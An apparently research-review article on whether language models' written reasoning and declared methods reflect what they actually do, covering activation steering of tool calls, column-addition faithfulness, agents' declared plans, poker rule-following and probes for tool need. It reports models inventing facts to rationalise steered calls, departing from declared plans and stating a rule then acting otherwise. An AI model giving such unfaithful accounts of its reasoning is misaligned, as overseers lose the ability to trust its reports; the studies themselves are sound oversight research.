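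Steering in the other direction produced a different kind of argument. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model called a search tool straight away. The steered model wrote that the tool might need the state as well as the city. It produced nearly three times as much reasoning as the unsteered model, then asked the user for more information.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify how steering had changed the reasoning. The two judges agreed on the category for 58 of the tool calls that steering added to Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the model had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. In the other five, it had acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds. When steering removed calls, the reasoning most often became longer and more hesitant. The judges were told which response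 came from the steered model, which may have affected their classifications.

Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret these cases as rationalisation, in which the model justifies a decision that the steering has already determined. The vector may instead have made the model more likely to write sentences in favour of the tool, which the model then followed. In that case, the chain of thought would have helped cause the decision. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Giving the steered reasoning to an unsteered model as a prefill would help, because that model has no steered decision to justify.

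On both readings, the reasoning is a poor guide to why the decision changed. It doesn't mention the added vector, and without the vector the same request led to the opposite conclusion. But the situation is artificial, because the cause came from outside both the conversation and the model's normal operation. A model that gives false reasons for a choice researchers imposed may still give true reasons for its ordinary choices.

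### Changing which tool the model calls

Wu and colleagues tried to switch a call from one tool to another. Their prompts ended with the opening of a tool call, so the experimenters had in effect decided that there would be a call, and the model's next words had to be a tool's name. To switch from tool *a* to tool *b*, they subtracted *a*'s tool vector from *b*'s, multiplied the result by 0.7, and added it to the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They did this only once, and the model then wrote the rest of the call normally.

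With 15 tools, there are 210 ordered pairs of a starting tool and a target. Wu and colleagues tested steering on requests they had not used to compute the tool vectors. Across eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering switched the call to the target in 56–78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched the call in at most three of the 210 pairs.

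Many of the failures came from the tools' names. In the main experiment, the steering acted on the last layer, so it could change only the first token of the name. Four tool names began with "get", including `get_weather` and `get_news`. Steering a weather request towards the news tool raised the score of "get", which the model was going to write anyway, and the model then finished the name as `get_weather`. This made 45 of the 210 pairs impossible to switch. The models switched 72–99% of the remaining 165.

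Steering never switched calls between near-synonyms such as `send_email` and `send_message`. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the vectors for such tools being almost parallel, which leaves little difference to add. Those two names also share a first word, so the limit on last-layer steering may be enough to explain the failure. In a separate test with ten similar tools, steering switched most calls, but it worked less well the more alike the two tools were.

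The figures were lower on realistic tool lists, ranging from 47% to 77% for airline tools, from 10% to 77% for retail tools and from 23% to 37% for ToolBench, a collection of real programming interfaces. On ToolBench, steering usually moved the call to the right domain, such as finance, but often not to the right tool within it. The hidden state at the end of the prompt may represent the general kind of tool, and the model may select the exact one as it writes the name.

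Steering at the last layer might only make the target tool's name more likely, because that layer feeds directly into the scores for the next token. To see whether the tool vectors contained anything else, Wu and colleagues built an "output direction" from the weights that turn the final hidden state into scores for the tools' names. They compared it with the steering direction layer by layer in three models. At the last layer, the output direction switched at least as many calls as the steering direction. In the middle layers, the steering direction switched more calls.

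Wu and colleagues also removed the parts of the steering direction that lay along the output directions of the 15 tools. At the middle layers where the steering direction had its greatest advantage, 92–100% of its switches still occurred. At the last layer, at most two of the 210 pairs still switched. This is good evidence that the middle layers contain something about the choice of tool other than a raised score for its name. They picked the best layers using the evaluation requests, but the advantage remained on other requests.

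### When the name is already in the text

After a switch, the rest of the call often changed to suit the new tool. Gemma 3 4B normally answered "What is the weather in Tokyo?" by calling the weather tool with the input "Tokyo". When steering switched it to the search tool, it supplied the query "weather in Tokyo". When steering switched it to the calculator on a request to translate "hello" into French, it entered `translate('hello', 'fr')` as the expression to calculate.

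Steering may not have changed a whole plan. Wu and colleagues tested this by writing the target tool's name into the prompt as a prefill, without steering. For Gemma 3 4B, the arguments had the right form for the new tool in 70% of 30 cases, both after a prefill and after steering. For Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 27% after a prefill and 23% after steering. For Llama 3.1 8B, they were 53% and 43%, but the difference disappeared when Wu and colleagues counted only the cases in which steering had switched the name.

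The written name is therefore enough to produce the adaptation. Once "search" appears in the text, a query usually follows. The network doesn't need to have chosen the search tool, or to retain any trace of how the name got there.

The adaptation could also be superficial. When Wu and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B from the alarm tool to the stock-price tool on the request "Set alarm for 7am", it filled in the ticker symbol for Apple, which suited the tool but had nothing to do with the request. When the researchers replaced familiar argument names with labels such as "p1" and "p2", far fewer calls had the right form, which suggests that the models relied heavily on the wording of the tool's description.

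A model in this position could easily name the tool it was using, because the name is already in the text. It would give the same correct answer whether it had chosen the tool itself, a researcher had steered it to that tool, or someone else had typed the name.

### Choosing without disclosing

None of these experiments asked the model what it was about to do. A direction that controls the tool call has some route to the tokens that make it, and Gong and colleagues traced parts of that route through attention heads and MLP layers. To report its choice, the model would need another route, from the same state to a sentence such as "I am going to use the calculator". A network could make the call without having this second route, just as Bai and colleagues' networks could select a statistical procedure without being able to name it.

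Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, come closest to studying both parts, although their models choose between sources rather than tools. They gave a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters a question and two documents with incompatible answers. For example, one document says the first Pokémon game came out in 1996 and the other says 1989. The model often gives one of the answers without mentioning the disagreement.

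Assefa and Cho could tell from the hidden state at layer 13 which document the answer followed, with an AUROC of 0.994. The result held when they swapped the order of the documents, so it did not depend only on which one came first. They took this reading while the model was producing the answer, and readings from the end of the prompt and the start of the response were much weaker. The high figure is therefore not evidence of an early choice.

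Steering changed which document the model followed. In 200 test cases, the unsteered model followed the second document 51.5% of the time. Steering towards that document raised the figure to 74.7% of the cases in which the answer clearly followed one document, and steering away from it lowered the figure to 32.2%. Steering in a random direction left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. The effect was far weaker in Gemma 3 1B, where steering flipped 28 of 960 answers and a random direction flipped two.

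Assefa and Cho then told the Qwen model to describe any disagreement between the documents before answering. It acknowledged the conflict in only 35.3% of 1,500 responses. The best signal for whether it would do so was at layer 17, just before the response began. This signal was in a different place from the one for the choice of document and was considerably weaker, with an AUROC of 0.77. Assefa and Cho selected 109 cases in which the model had ignored the instruction and didn't seem to know the answer without the documents. Steering along the disclosure direction made it acknowledge the conflict in up to 29 of them. Adding a second direction, meant to stop it from settling on one side, raised the number to 46.

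The state that tracks the model's choice of document is thus largely separate from the state that makes it mention the conflict. Even the 46 successes fall short of self-report, because the disagreement between 1996 and 1989 is in the documents, and a model can point it out without any information about which document its own answer was going to follow.

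## Comparisons of the method a model states with the method it carries out

Once a tool's name is in the text, the rest of the call usually suits that tool, even when a researcher typed the name. But a tool call is only a few words long. A model that announces column addition or a ten-step plan has much more to write, and so has more chances to depart from what it announced. Researchers can look for departures by comparing the announcement with what the model does next. Changing or hiding the written words is a stronger test, because an announcement and an action can match without one causing the other.

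### Column addition on the page

Column addition works from right to left. If a column contains the digits *a* and *b* and receives a carry *c* from the column before, its total is

*r* = *a* + *b* + *c*

The last digit of *r* goes into the answer, and the next column receives a carry of 1 if *r* is 10 or more. With digits 6 and 8 and a carry of 1, the total is 15, so the answer gets a 5 and the next column gets a 1. Without the incoming carry, the total would be 14, and only the answer digit would change, to 4. A researcher who changes the carry therefore knows what the model should write next.

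*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compares three versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, taken from successive stages of its training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it to favour the better of two responses. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, and produces the final model.

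The most informative test used faulty working. Dalton had the SFT model write out its steps for 100 sums, then prefilled both the SFT model and the final model with those steps, stopping just before the answer. On ten of the sums, the steps led to a wrong answer, although both models got these sums right when they answered directly. Given the faulty steps, the SFT model gave the wrong answer they led to all ten times. The final model did so seven times and gave the correct answer three times.

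Ten sums is a small sample, and the models may have assembled the answer from the last few lines without following the procedure. Still, the written steps overrode an answer the models could produce without them.

Accuracy fell even further when Dalton cut the steps off two-thirds of the way through and asked for the answer. The models got only 17–22% of the 100 sums right, compared with 98–99% when they had no steps at all. The network may still have had enough information to answer correctly, but text that breaks off mid-calculation can make an intermediate number the most likely continuation. Datta and colleagues force answers with a similar interruption, which may itself have caused some of the changes they counted on numerical problems.

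Dalton also hid individual statements from the model, using a technique from *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 paper by Bogdan and colleagues. The text stays the same, but no later position can attend to the hidden statement in any layer. The statement's importance is the amount by which this shifts the probabilities of later tokens. Dalton measured the shift by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

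importance = max(largest average shift in any later statement, average shift in the answer)

In addition problems, statements that used a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", were more important to the DPO and final models than to the SFT model. Restating the problem mattered little to any of them. In subtraction problems, the most important group of statements was headings such as "Step 3: Subtract the tens place". These headings come closest in the experiment to naming a method, since they announce a step without giving a result.

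However, a heading may have a high importance score only because it helps predict the wording of the next line. The score counts any change in the probabilities, including harmless ones. On average, hiding a statement slightly raised the probability of the answer already in the text.

So Dalton also let the models write their own continuations while part of the working was hidden. Hiding only the statement that used a carry did little more damage than hiding a random statement, probably because the line before it also mentioned the carry. Hiding both lines reduced the final model's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while hiding a random pair reduced it to 78.6%. The models also made more mistakes in other columns and sometimes failed to finish, so the loss of the carry can't explain all the damage.

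### Looking for the carry inside the network

A model that writes correct columns might also keep track of carries internally. Dalton trained linear probes on the SFT and final models to predict whether a given column would receive a carry. At the last token of the prompt, the probes were right 71.1% of the time for the SFT model and 73.8% for the final model, averaged over layers, compared with 57.3% for always choosing the more common answer. Two-thirds of the way through the working, their accuracy was 57.2% and 60.8%, little or no better than this baseline.

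Dalton emphasises that the probes gave similar results for the two models. Their low scores during the working are at least as important here, because the model is supposed to be using the carries at that stage. These scores do not prove that the information was missing, since the probes read one token chosen by its position in the response, regardless of which column the model was working on.

Dalton then tried to change the carry in three ways, using sums in which the change should alter only one digit of the answer:

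- Steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering in random directions.
- A method called distributed alignment search learned which part of the hidden state to swap between two sums with opposite carries. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the SFT model and 12.5% for the final model.
- Replacing the entire hidden state at one layer, for the eight tokens just before the column, never produced the predicted answer in another 64 pairs.

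The failures could mean that the network spreads the carry over many positions and layers, or that it doesn't represent a carry in the expected form. Another possible explanation is that the earlier lines of the sums in the alignment search stated the carry in words. The model could still use those words when processing later tokens after the swap, which could counteract an edit at one layer.

In one example, Dalton looked at the column 6 + 8 + 1 = 15 without changing the carry. He used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which tokens a middle-layer hidden state would lead the model to write. Just before the 15, at layer 23 of 32, the lens gave 14 a higher probability than 15 in every version of the model (0.030 and 0.012 in the final model). The network may add 6 and 8 first and include the carry in a later layer. But this is a single example, and Dalton had fitted the lens to the base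 model, so the small probabilities may partly reflect a poor fit.

| Measure (%) | SFT | DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when answering at once | 79.1 | 83.3 | 86.9 |
| Correct after written steps | 84.1 | 80.8 | 93.1 |
| Carry probe, end of prompt | 71.1 | not tested | 73.8 |
| Carry probe, two-thirds through the steps | 57.2 | not tested | 60.8 |
| Predicted answer after learned carry swap | 1.6 | not tested | 12.5 |
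| Correct with two carry statements hidden | 57.1 | 60.7 | 53.6 |
| Correct with a random pair hidden | 89.3 | 71.4 | 78.6 |

Writing out the steps clearly improved only the final model's accuracy, and its gain was not significantly larger than the SFT model's. The comparison excludes sums on which a model never finished its response, including 93 of 384 for the final model. Hiding the DPO model's working changed its later predictions a lot, but writing out the working didn't make the model more accurate.

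### Plans that agents declare

Column addition has a fixed next step, whereas an agent that fixes software or navigates a website has many possible next actions. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, asked models to declare one of four planning modes and write a plan before starting:

- A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps, with no revision.
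- A sequential plan allows the agent to revise the remaining steps after each result.
- A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals with steps of their own.
- A search plan proposes several alternative plans, tries each one and picks the best attempt.

The model then worked through the task one action at a time, reading the result of each. The plan stayed in its input, but nothing forced the model to follow it. Afterwards, a program matched the planned steps to the actions. A run passed only if all the steps it could match appeared in the declared order, though the model could take extra actions in between.

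The tasks came from four benchmarks: household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld), tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). The table gives the percentage of runs that passed.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
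| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

Oota and colleagues summarise the first three rows as 22–45%, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on software repairs. Their text gives 65.6–69.1% for WebArena, which doesn't match their table, so the last row is less certain than the others.

Long plans rarely passed. On ALFWorld, the pass rate was 37–50% for plans of four or five steps, 5–21% for six or seven, and about 1% or less for eight to ten. Some decline is inevitable because a single missed step fails the whole plan. If 40% of plans pass at one length and every step is equally reliable, 16% should pass at twice that length. The Mind2Web results roughly fit this pattern, but the drop on ALFWorld is much steeper.

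These figures probably overstate how often agents abandoned their plans. Agents had at most 24 actions, so one that followed its plan but ran out of actions would fail the test. The test also seems too strict for sequential plans, since an agent that declares one has said that it may revise its steps. For example, an agent that plans to take a tomato from the fridge, finds none there and takes one from the countertop has done what a sequential planner should do, but it has missed a declared step.

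Oota and colleagues' other measure is a plan-adherence score. A language model acting as judge reads the plan and the record of actions and gives a score from 0 to 3. A run gets 3 if it completes nearly all of the plan, 2 if it completes most of it but leaves out something meaningful, 1 if it completes only a small part and 0 if it doesn't meaningfully follow the plan. If the agent openly revises its plan, the judge uses the revised version. The run with the tomato could therefore score 3 and still fail the test of order.

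People also disagree about what counts as following a plan. Two annotators judged 100 ALFWorld runs and gave the same verdict on 71 of them. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.35. The program's kappa with each annotator was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. The program may therefore be no worse than a human judge, but neither gives a precise measure of how many plans the agents broke.

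The mode a model declares seems to depend more on its habits than on the task. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek declared a sequential plan for at least 808 of the 1,341 tasks in every round of testing, while Gemma declared a hierarchical plan for at least 1,047. To test whether the choices suited particular tasks, Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's declarations among the tasks and looked up how often the resulting modes succeeded. The original declarations did no better than expected by chance. Declarations might still depend on the task in ways that don't affect success, but they are poor evidence that the model has worked out which method the task needs.

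### Stated decisions in poker

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), language models played Texas Hold'em poker against each other. A model might reason about its cards, state a decision and then write an action in a fixed format for the game program to carry out. The result of comparing the decision with the action depended on how Wang identified the decision.

The first method searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match as the decision. By this measure, Claude Haiku 4.5's action contradicted its decision 26.4% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 22.0%. The second method took the decision from a separate line that the prompt required, such as "DECISION: call", and the rates fell to 0.7% for Haiku and 1.8% for Flash-Lite. DeepSeek-Reasoner's rate from the explicit line was 1.4%, and its answers contained almost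 no reasoning to search for phrases.

The phrase search fails because players discuss options that they don't choose. For example, a player might write that it should raise, then add that against a more cautious opponent it would be best to call. The search would record "call" and count the raise that followed as a contradiction. It also found no decision in 49% of Haiku's responses and 24% of Flash-Lite's, so the rates cover only the responses that contained a suitable phrase.

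The two Haiku figures don't seem to come from the same responses. Their confidence intervals are consistent with about 200 decisions for the phrase search and nearly 2,000 for the explicit line. The Flash-Lite figures are both consistent with a single set of about 440 decisions, so they are better evidence that the phrase search caused most of the apparent contradictions.

The low rates are also less impressive because the model writes "DECISION: call" shortly before the action, so it only has to repeat one word in another format. A match also doesn't show that the written decision determined the action, because whatever made the model write "call" the first time could have made it write "call" again. An experimenter could test this by changing the word to "fold" and letting the model continue. The evidence for DeepSeek-Reasoner is also incomplete, because 38% of its responses in the test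 ended without a usable decision line.

Wang found a weaker link between the reasoning and the decision. In a separate test, players had to write down their equity (their estimated chance of winning the hand) and the pot odds, which are the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call. They also had to write out a rule:

- Fold if equity is below the pot odds.
- Raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds.
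- Otherwise, call.

In one hand, Haiku gave an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. The rule required a raise because the equity was above 0.217. Haiku wrote out the rule but called, giving as its reason that its hand was only marginally strong. Wang counted 218 such misapplications among 1,928 decisions, or about 11%. In all but one, Haiku made a more cautious choice than the rule required. The rate for DeepSeek-Reasoner was about 3%.

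Haiku could apparently compare the numbers. When instructed to apply the rule mechanically and not to second-guess it, Haiku misapplied it in 6.8% of decisions, down from 13.9%. Arithmetic mistakes would also have produced some choices that were too bold.

The prompt supplied the rule's exact wording and required players to copy it, although Wang describes the rule as the agent's own. The rule is crude, and a good player might have reasons to call where the rule requires a raise. Haiku's explanation, that the hand was only marginally strong, may be closer to what determined the decision than the rule was. The experiment still shows that a model can write out a procedure, supply the right inputs and then reach its decision in some other way, so that someone who read only the rule would predict the wrong action.

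### Algorithms in generated code

Code is unusual because a program both states a method and carries it out. If a model writes a recursive function, which solves a problem by calling itself on smaller parts, the computer will run that recursion. This still leaves open what led the model to choose recursion.

*The Invisible Lottery* (Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler, 2026) gave models programming tasks that several algorithms can solve and added short cues to the prompts. The study covered 46,535 runs across 11 tasks and 15 model configurations, and classified the algorithm in each program from the structure of its code.

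Cues about priorities had large effects. When the task was to traverse a tree (a branching data structure), 89% of programs used recursion if the cue stressed readability, and none did if it stressed saving memory. Less direct cues also affected the choice of method. For a program that evaluates arithmetic expressions, 70% of responses used a risky built-in shortcut when the prompt described the project as a prototype, compared with 6% when it mentioned an interview. For a Fibonacci numbers task, 43% of programs used an advanced matrix method when the prompt gave the model an academic persona, and none did with a junior persona.

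Narula and colleagues also tried cues that should not have affected the algorithm, such as team names and colour themes. They report that 48.2% of combinations of model, task and type of irrelevant cue showed a shift of more than 15 percentage points. Much of this could be noise, because these combinations usually had five runs for each cue, so a single run with a different algorithm moves the rate by 20 points. Even with an unchanged prompt and a temperature of 0, about one in six sets of runs contained more than one kind of algorithm.

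Some irrelevant cues seem to have affected which method the programs used. In the Fibonacci task, 35% of programs used a memory-saving method when the prompt had no such cue, compared with 68–84% when it included an irrelevant label. These figures pool many more runs.

Counting how often each algorithm appears can show that a cue affected the code, but not whether the model noticed the cue or could report its influence. If a model said it had chosen recursion for clarity, nothing in the code would confirm that reason. The project label might have led to the choice instead.

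### When a stated method binds

Written text has the most influence when the next step needs information from it. In Dalton's addition experiments, hiding a statement shifted the probabilities in the next statement by an average KL divergence of 0.75 to 1.42 nats. Eleven or more statements later, the average shift was only 0.01 to 0.02 nats. An early statement can still affect the answer through the statements in between, as a carry does when it passes from one column to the next. The steps in a plan for household chores depend less on each other. By the eighth step, recent actions and their results may be a better guide to what to do next than a list written at the start.

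Outside software can hold a model to its declared method for longer. Oota and colleagues built a separate control program for each planning mode and let the model's declaration determine which one ran. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48% with the ordinary loop to 72%, and Gemma's rose from 15% to 56%. The software fixed the order of the steps but couldn't guarantee that the models completed them. When Oota and colleagues ran the hierarchical program on every ALFWorld task, the models completed all the planned steps in only 30–41% of cases.

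Part of the improvement probably came from the control programs, since the program for search plans gives the model several attempts. On WebArena, DeepSeek did no better with the control programs than without them. But the declaration now had a definite effect, as a tool call does when software reads it and runs the tool. An ordinary sentence such as "I will use the calculator" has no such effect, and a model can write it without making the call.

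User instructions can also constrain the model, but some do so more than others. Narula and colleagues found that naming the algorithm in the prompt was the most reliable of the remedies they tried for unwanted cues. Wang's poker rule was much less effective. In a version of the game without visible reasoning, adding a similar rule to the prompt didn't reliably bring the players' actions closer to it. This may be because a named algorithm shapes the program from its first lines, while a poker player can ignore the rule by writing "call" instead of "raise".

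A stated method is just a label if the model could have produced the same output without using it. Haiku's stated poker rule was a label in the hands where Haiku overrode it, and possibly in some hands where its choice happened to match the rule. The written carries in Dalton's sums were more than labels, because hiding them made the models' answers worse.

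## Tests of whether models call tools when they need them

Whether a model should use a calculator for a sum depends on whether it can do the sum unaided, which varies between models. If a model consistently calls tools for the questions it would otherwise get wrong, it may be using information about its own abilities. But it may just be using a good rule of thumb about which questions are hard, and these explanations are difficult to distinguish in most experiments.

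### Learning to make useful calls

*Toolformer* (2023), an early method for teaching models to call tools, took account of what the particular model could do. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to insert possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and three other tools into a large collection of ordinary text. They then ran the calls and checked whether each result helped the model predict the words that came next.

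Their measure was the model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually follow:

*L* = −Σ *w*ⱼ log P(token *j* | everything before it)

The weights *w*ⱼ shrink to zero after five tokens, so a call has to help right away. *L*⁺ is the loss when the model sees both the call and its result. *L*⁻ is the loss without the result, either with the call in place or with no call at all, whichever is lower. They kept a call only if

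*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold set for each tool. Take the sentence "Pittsburgh is also known as the Steel City". Asking a question-answering tool for the city's other name returns "Steel City", which makes the next words much easier to predict, so the call stays. Asking which country Pittsburgh is in returns "United States", which doesn't help, so the call goes. If GPT-J had already been almost certain of "Steel City", the useful question would have gone too.

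The filter thus responds to the model's own weaknesses, but it runs in the researchers' program, not in the model. GPT-J was then trained only to continue text that contained the surviving calls. It could do this by learning the contexts in which calls usually appear, such as a percentage that follows two totals. The training does not require it to represent that it would have got the percentage wrong.

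On three sets of maths problems, the trained model called the calculator for 97.9% of examples. It answered 29–44% correctly, compared with 6–15% when Schick and colleagues disabled the calls. Calling nearly every time is sensible for a model this weak at arithmetic, but a habit of calling on anything that looks like maths would produce the same figures. The decoding rule also helped raise the rate, because it started a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next tokens.

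### Taking the tool away

A test of judgement needs some questions that the model can answer unaided and some that it can't. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a benchmark, When2Tool. It has 18 environments, each with its own tools and type of task. Fifteen have single-step tasks, and three have tasks with three steps in which each result feeds the next.

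The environments cover three reasons for using a tool. In some, the arithmetic may be too hard for the model, with tasks ranging from 20 + 20 to the determinant of a 5 × 5 matrix. In others, the model may lack a fact. The easy questions ask for facts such as the capital of France, and the hard ones ask about invented people and events that no model could have read about. The rest involve simple but long procedures, such as tracing a program through 20 rounds of a loop.

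Sun and colleagues measured tool need by having six open models attempt tasks without tools. On average, the models solved 69.4% of easy tasks, 54.4% of medium tasks and 15.5% of hard ones. Performance varied widely between models, with the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, solving only 37.0% of the easy tasks and Qwen3-32B solving 82.8%.

With the tools back, the models used them freely. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. An instruction to use tools only if necessary removed an average of just 0.06 calls per task. A warning that tools were expensive removed 0.46 calls per task, but it also lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. The warning removed about 0.55 calls per easy task and 0.35 per hard one, so the models were somewhat selective, but not nearly enough. Sun and colleagues go a little too far in calling these reductions indiscriminate.

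Sun and colleagues then told the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Qwen3-14B made 1,589 calls on the 2,250 single-step tasks instead of 2,211, and its accuracy slipped from 93.7% to 92.0%. Accuracy fell much further for the two Llama models, from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote that they were going to call a tool but almost never produced a valid call. Llama-3.1-8B made about two calls in total, and Llama-3.3-70B made none.

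In these cases, the models announced a tool call but didn't make one. Sun and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that the models hold information about whether a tool is needed but can't express it in text. But a model that announces a tool call has expressed that information. It may have judged correctly that the task needed a tool and failed only to produce the call in the required format.

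### A probe that chooses the opening sentence

Sun and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether a model would fail a task without tools, using hidden states from every layer at the end of the prompt. They trained it on 900 tasks, and its AUROC on the 2,250 test tasks ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across the six models.

They use the probe in a method called Probe&Prefill. After the model processes the prompt, the probe uses its hidden state to estimate the probability that the task needs a tool. If the probability is below a threshold, the program starts the model's answer with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts the answer with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then continues the answer and can still ignore that sentence.

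With a threshold of 0.5, the method cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, averaged over the six models. Results varied widely between models, with Llama-3.1-8B losing 9.8 points of accuracy and Llama-3.3-70B gaining 5.2.

The gain for the 70B model probably had little to do with the probe. Raising the threshold makes more answers begin with the "directly" sentence, but the model made 2,804 to 2,976 calls at all five thresholds, and its accuracy ranged only from 88.3% to 89.2%, so the choice of sentence hardly mattered. At every threshold, the model made far fewer calls than the 4,377 it made with no added sentence, so almost any confident opening might have helped. Assigning the two sentences at random would test this.

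Qwen3-14B did follow the sentence. Over the same range of thresholds, its calls fell from 2,128 to 347 and its accuracy from 94.3% to 66.0%. The model continued from the written decision as if it were its own, as with a tool name that someone else had typed. On the three-step tasks, where the Llama models called tools too rarely, the method's best threshold instead raised Llama-3.3-70B's calls by 82% and its accuracy from 62.4% to 80.3%.

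Sun and colleagues compared the probe with simpler sources of advice, using the same prefilled sentences and Qwen3-4B. For one of these, they asked the model whether it could solve the task without tools and measured the probability of "No". At about 0.76 calls per task, this gave an accuracy of 87.1%, compared with 90.4% for the probe. Relying on the model's own answer reduced accuracy by only 3.3 points, even though the probe had been trained on 900 labelled successes and failures.

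Training the model directly on such labels did not make its tool calls more selective. Sun and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 6,000 examples, each with a direct answer if the model had succeeded unaided or a tool call if it had failed. After training, it made 0.998 calls per task, up from 0.941. The researchers note that other training methods might do better.

### Calls compared with need

One unaided attempt is a rough measure of ability, because a model that usually fails may get lucky. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) had four models answer each question ten times without tools, at a temperature of 0.7, and classified a question as needing a tool if the model failed even once. This stricter rule also includes some questions that the model usually gets right. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, its chance of ten correct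 answers in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the rule would classify about 40% of such questions as needing a tool.

The researchers then offered the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A mismatch is an unnecessary call or a failure to make a needed one. The call rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

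| Model and questions | Tool needed (%) | Called when needed (%) | Called when not needed (%) | Mismatch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 14.4 | 76 | 45 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 20.9 | 30 | 15 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 40.6 | 26 | 14 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 52.1 | 25 | 31 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 26.3 | 32 | 18 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 31.3 | 40 | 34 | 41.8 |
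| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 27.9 | 43 | 21 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 27.2 | 26 | 17 | 32.8 |

In seven of the eight rows, the models would have had fewer mismatches if they had never called a tool. They usually called tools more often on questions that needed them, so they weren't choosing at random, but the difference was small. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator more often on problems it could already solve than on problems it couldn't.

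Qwen3-8B made far too many calls in arithmetic and too few on factual questions, so no general bias toward or against calling tools explains the errors. Counting all mismatches equally makes Qwen3-8B look worse than it would in practice, because an unneeded calculator call wastes a moment, while a missed one may produce a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B failed to make a needed call on only 3.5% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 39.0% for Llama-3.2-3B.

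### Recognising need and acting on it

The same researchers trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. They scored the probes by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Need was harder to predict than the call, especially for factual questions. In Llama-3.1-70B, the need probe reached an MCC of 0.4 at 86% of the layers and token positions tested for arithmetic, but at only 40% of them for TruthfulQA.

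They also compared the directions the two probes had learned, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. At the last layer of the last prompt token, where the network scores its next word, the similarity in the 70B model was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for TruthfulQA. The researchers argue that information about whether a tool is needed is present but has become disconnected from the choice to call a tool.

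Near-right angles are weak evidence for this by themselves, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The models' calls were also so weakly related to whether they needed a tool that probes trained on the two sets of labels would probably learn different things.

The researchers' main argument for a "knowing-doing gap" comes from tracing individual questions. They treated the need probe's output as the model's belief and asked where each mismatch arose. In most cases, the probe correctly identified whether a tool was needed, but the model did the opposite. This happened even when the probe was very confident.

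The researchers trained the probe to predict the need labels, but nobody trained the model's calls to match them. The probe should therefore agree with the labels more often than the calls do, so most mismatches would appear in the model's actions rather than in the probe's predictions, whether or not the model had any belief to act on. The researchers describe the evidence about the need signal as correlational.

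The signal is still useful. When the researchers used the probe's output to force or block tool calls on new questions, Qwen3-8B's mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% in arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA. Never calling a tool would have produced mismatch rates of roughly 14% and 26%, so the probe did more than stop excess calls.

Asking the models whether they needed a tool produced worse judgements. They answered "yes" or "no" before each question. In arithmetic, the MCC between these answers and actual need was between 0.07 and 0.23, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every TruthfulQA question. The models still mostly acted in line with their answers, and in arithmetic three of the four contradicted them in only 2–5% of cases.

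A model's written judgement of whether it needs a tool can therefore determine what it does next while carrying little information about its abilities. Asking for the judgement also altered the behaviour it was meant to measure. On 49% of the arithmetic problems, having to answer first changed whether Qwen3-8B called the calculator.

### Difficulty that any reader can see

The main objection to the claim that agents "already know" when they need tools is that a probe may only be detecting how difficult a question looks. Anyone can tell that a 5 × 5 determinant is harder than 20 + 20. If a network represents that apparent difficulty, a probe can use it to predict many of the model's failures without any information about the model itself.

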